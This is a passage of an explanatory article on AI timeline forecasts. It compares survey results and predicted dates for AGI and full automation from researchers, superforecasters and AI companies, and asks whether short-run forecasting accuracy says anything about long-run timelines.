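The grader thought the scenario too cautious about what AI would be able to do. *AI 2027*, written in much the same way, overestimated the pace of progress, which Lifland and Kokotajlo put at roughly 65% of the predicted rate in 2025. So the same author has erred in both directions, and the success of his first scenario did not guarantee that the next would get the pace right.

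### How far apart the dates are

AI researchers' forecasts in large surveys have moved earlier, but they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year later, with 2,778 respondents, the date was 2047. For automating every occupation, the date moved from 2164 to 2116 between the same two surveys. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two questions ought to have similar answers, yet in the later survey they differ by almost seventy years, far more than the thirteen-year shift in the task forecast.

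Those answers also predate reasoning models and today's coding agents. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. Its fifth round, published in February 2026, asked superforecasters when AI would forecast better than they do. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to a summary that called them "bullish" about that prospect.

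The next table sets the dates side by side. The events differ, so some of the spread comes from definitions.

| Who and when | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel laureates in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (median) |
| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2030 (median) |
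| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | 45% by the start of 2033 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 (even odds) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Artificial general intelligence | 2081 (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation automated | 2116 (even odds) |

Anthropic's forecast, discussed in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, will be the first to reach its predicted date. *The case for AGI by 2030* includes the 2081 and 2116 figures, which are old enough that many of the people who made those forecasts may have changed their minds.

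Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize and a prominent sceptic of early dates, gave his 2040 median for full automation in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026. He had previously argued for longer timelines of several decades. Even with a 2040 median, he gave roughly a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

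### Does a good year count for anything?

In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the next year's AI progress no more accurately than those with later dates. They averaged −0.014 on the survey's accuracy score for benchmarks, where higher is better, and those with later dates averaged +0.059, a difference well within chance. If short timelines came from a better understanding of AI, the first group's forecasts should have been more accurate. But everyone forecast the same five benchmarks over the same year, so the test could have missed a real difference in skill.

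The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between the short-run accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of long-term risks, so picking the most accurate forecasters wouldn't have settled the argument about those risks. Even Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in the survey about 2025, was already saying two months into 2026 that her next forecast of time horizons was much too low.

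This is partly because people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Erdil with Lifland, who had a much earlier date. They disagree largely about how much can be inferred from a high score about automating real work, and predicting the score correctly doesn't help resolve that. In METR's November tests, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's staff to use, but the staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam found that AI's time horizon on research work, at an 80% success rate, was about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark correctly and still been surprised by those numbers.

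Short-run results can still weaken some reasons for a late date. Someone who expected transformative AI late in the century because benchmarks would improve slowly has been wrong about benchmarks repeatedly since 2021. Those misses do little to weaken Erdil's reasons, which don't rely on slow benchmarks. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad result that arrived in 2025. In the same tournament, they gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while the experts gave a 9% chance.
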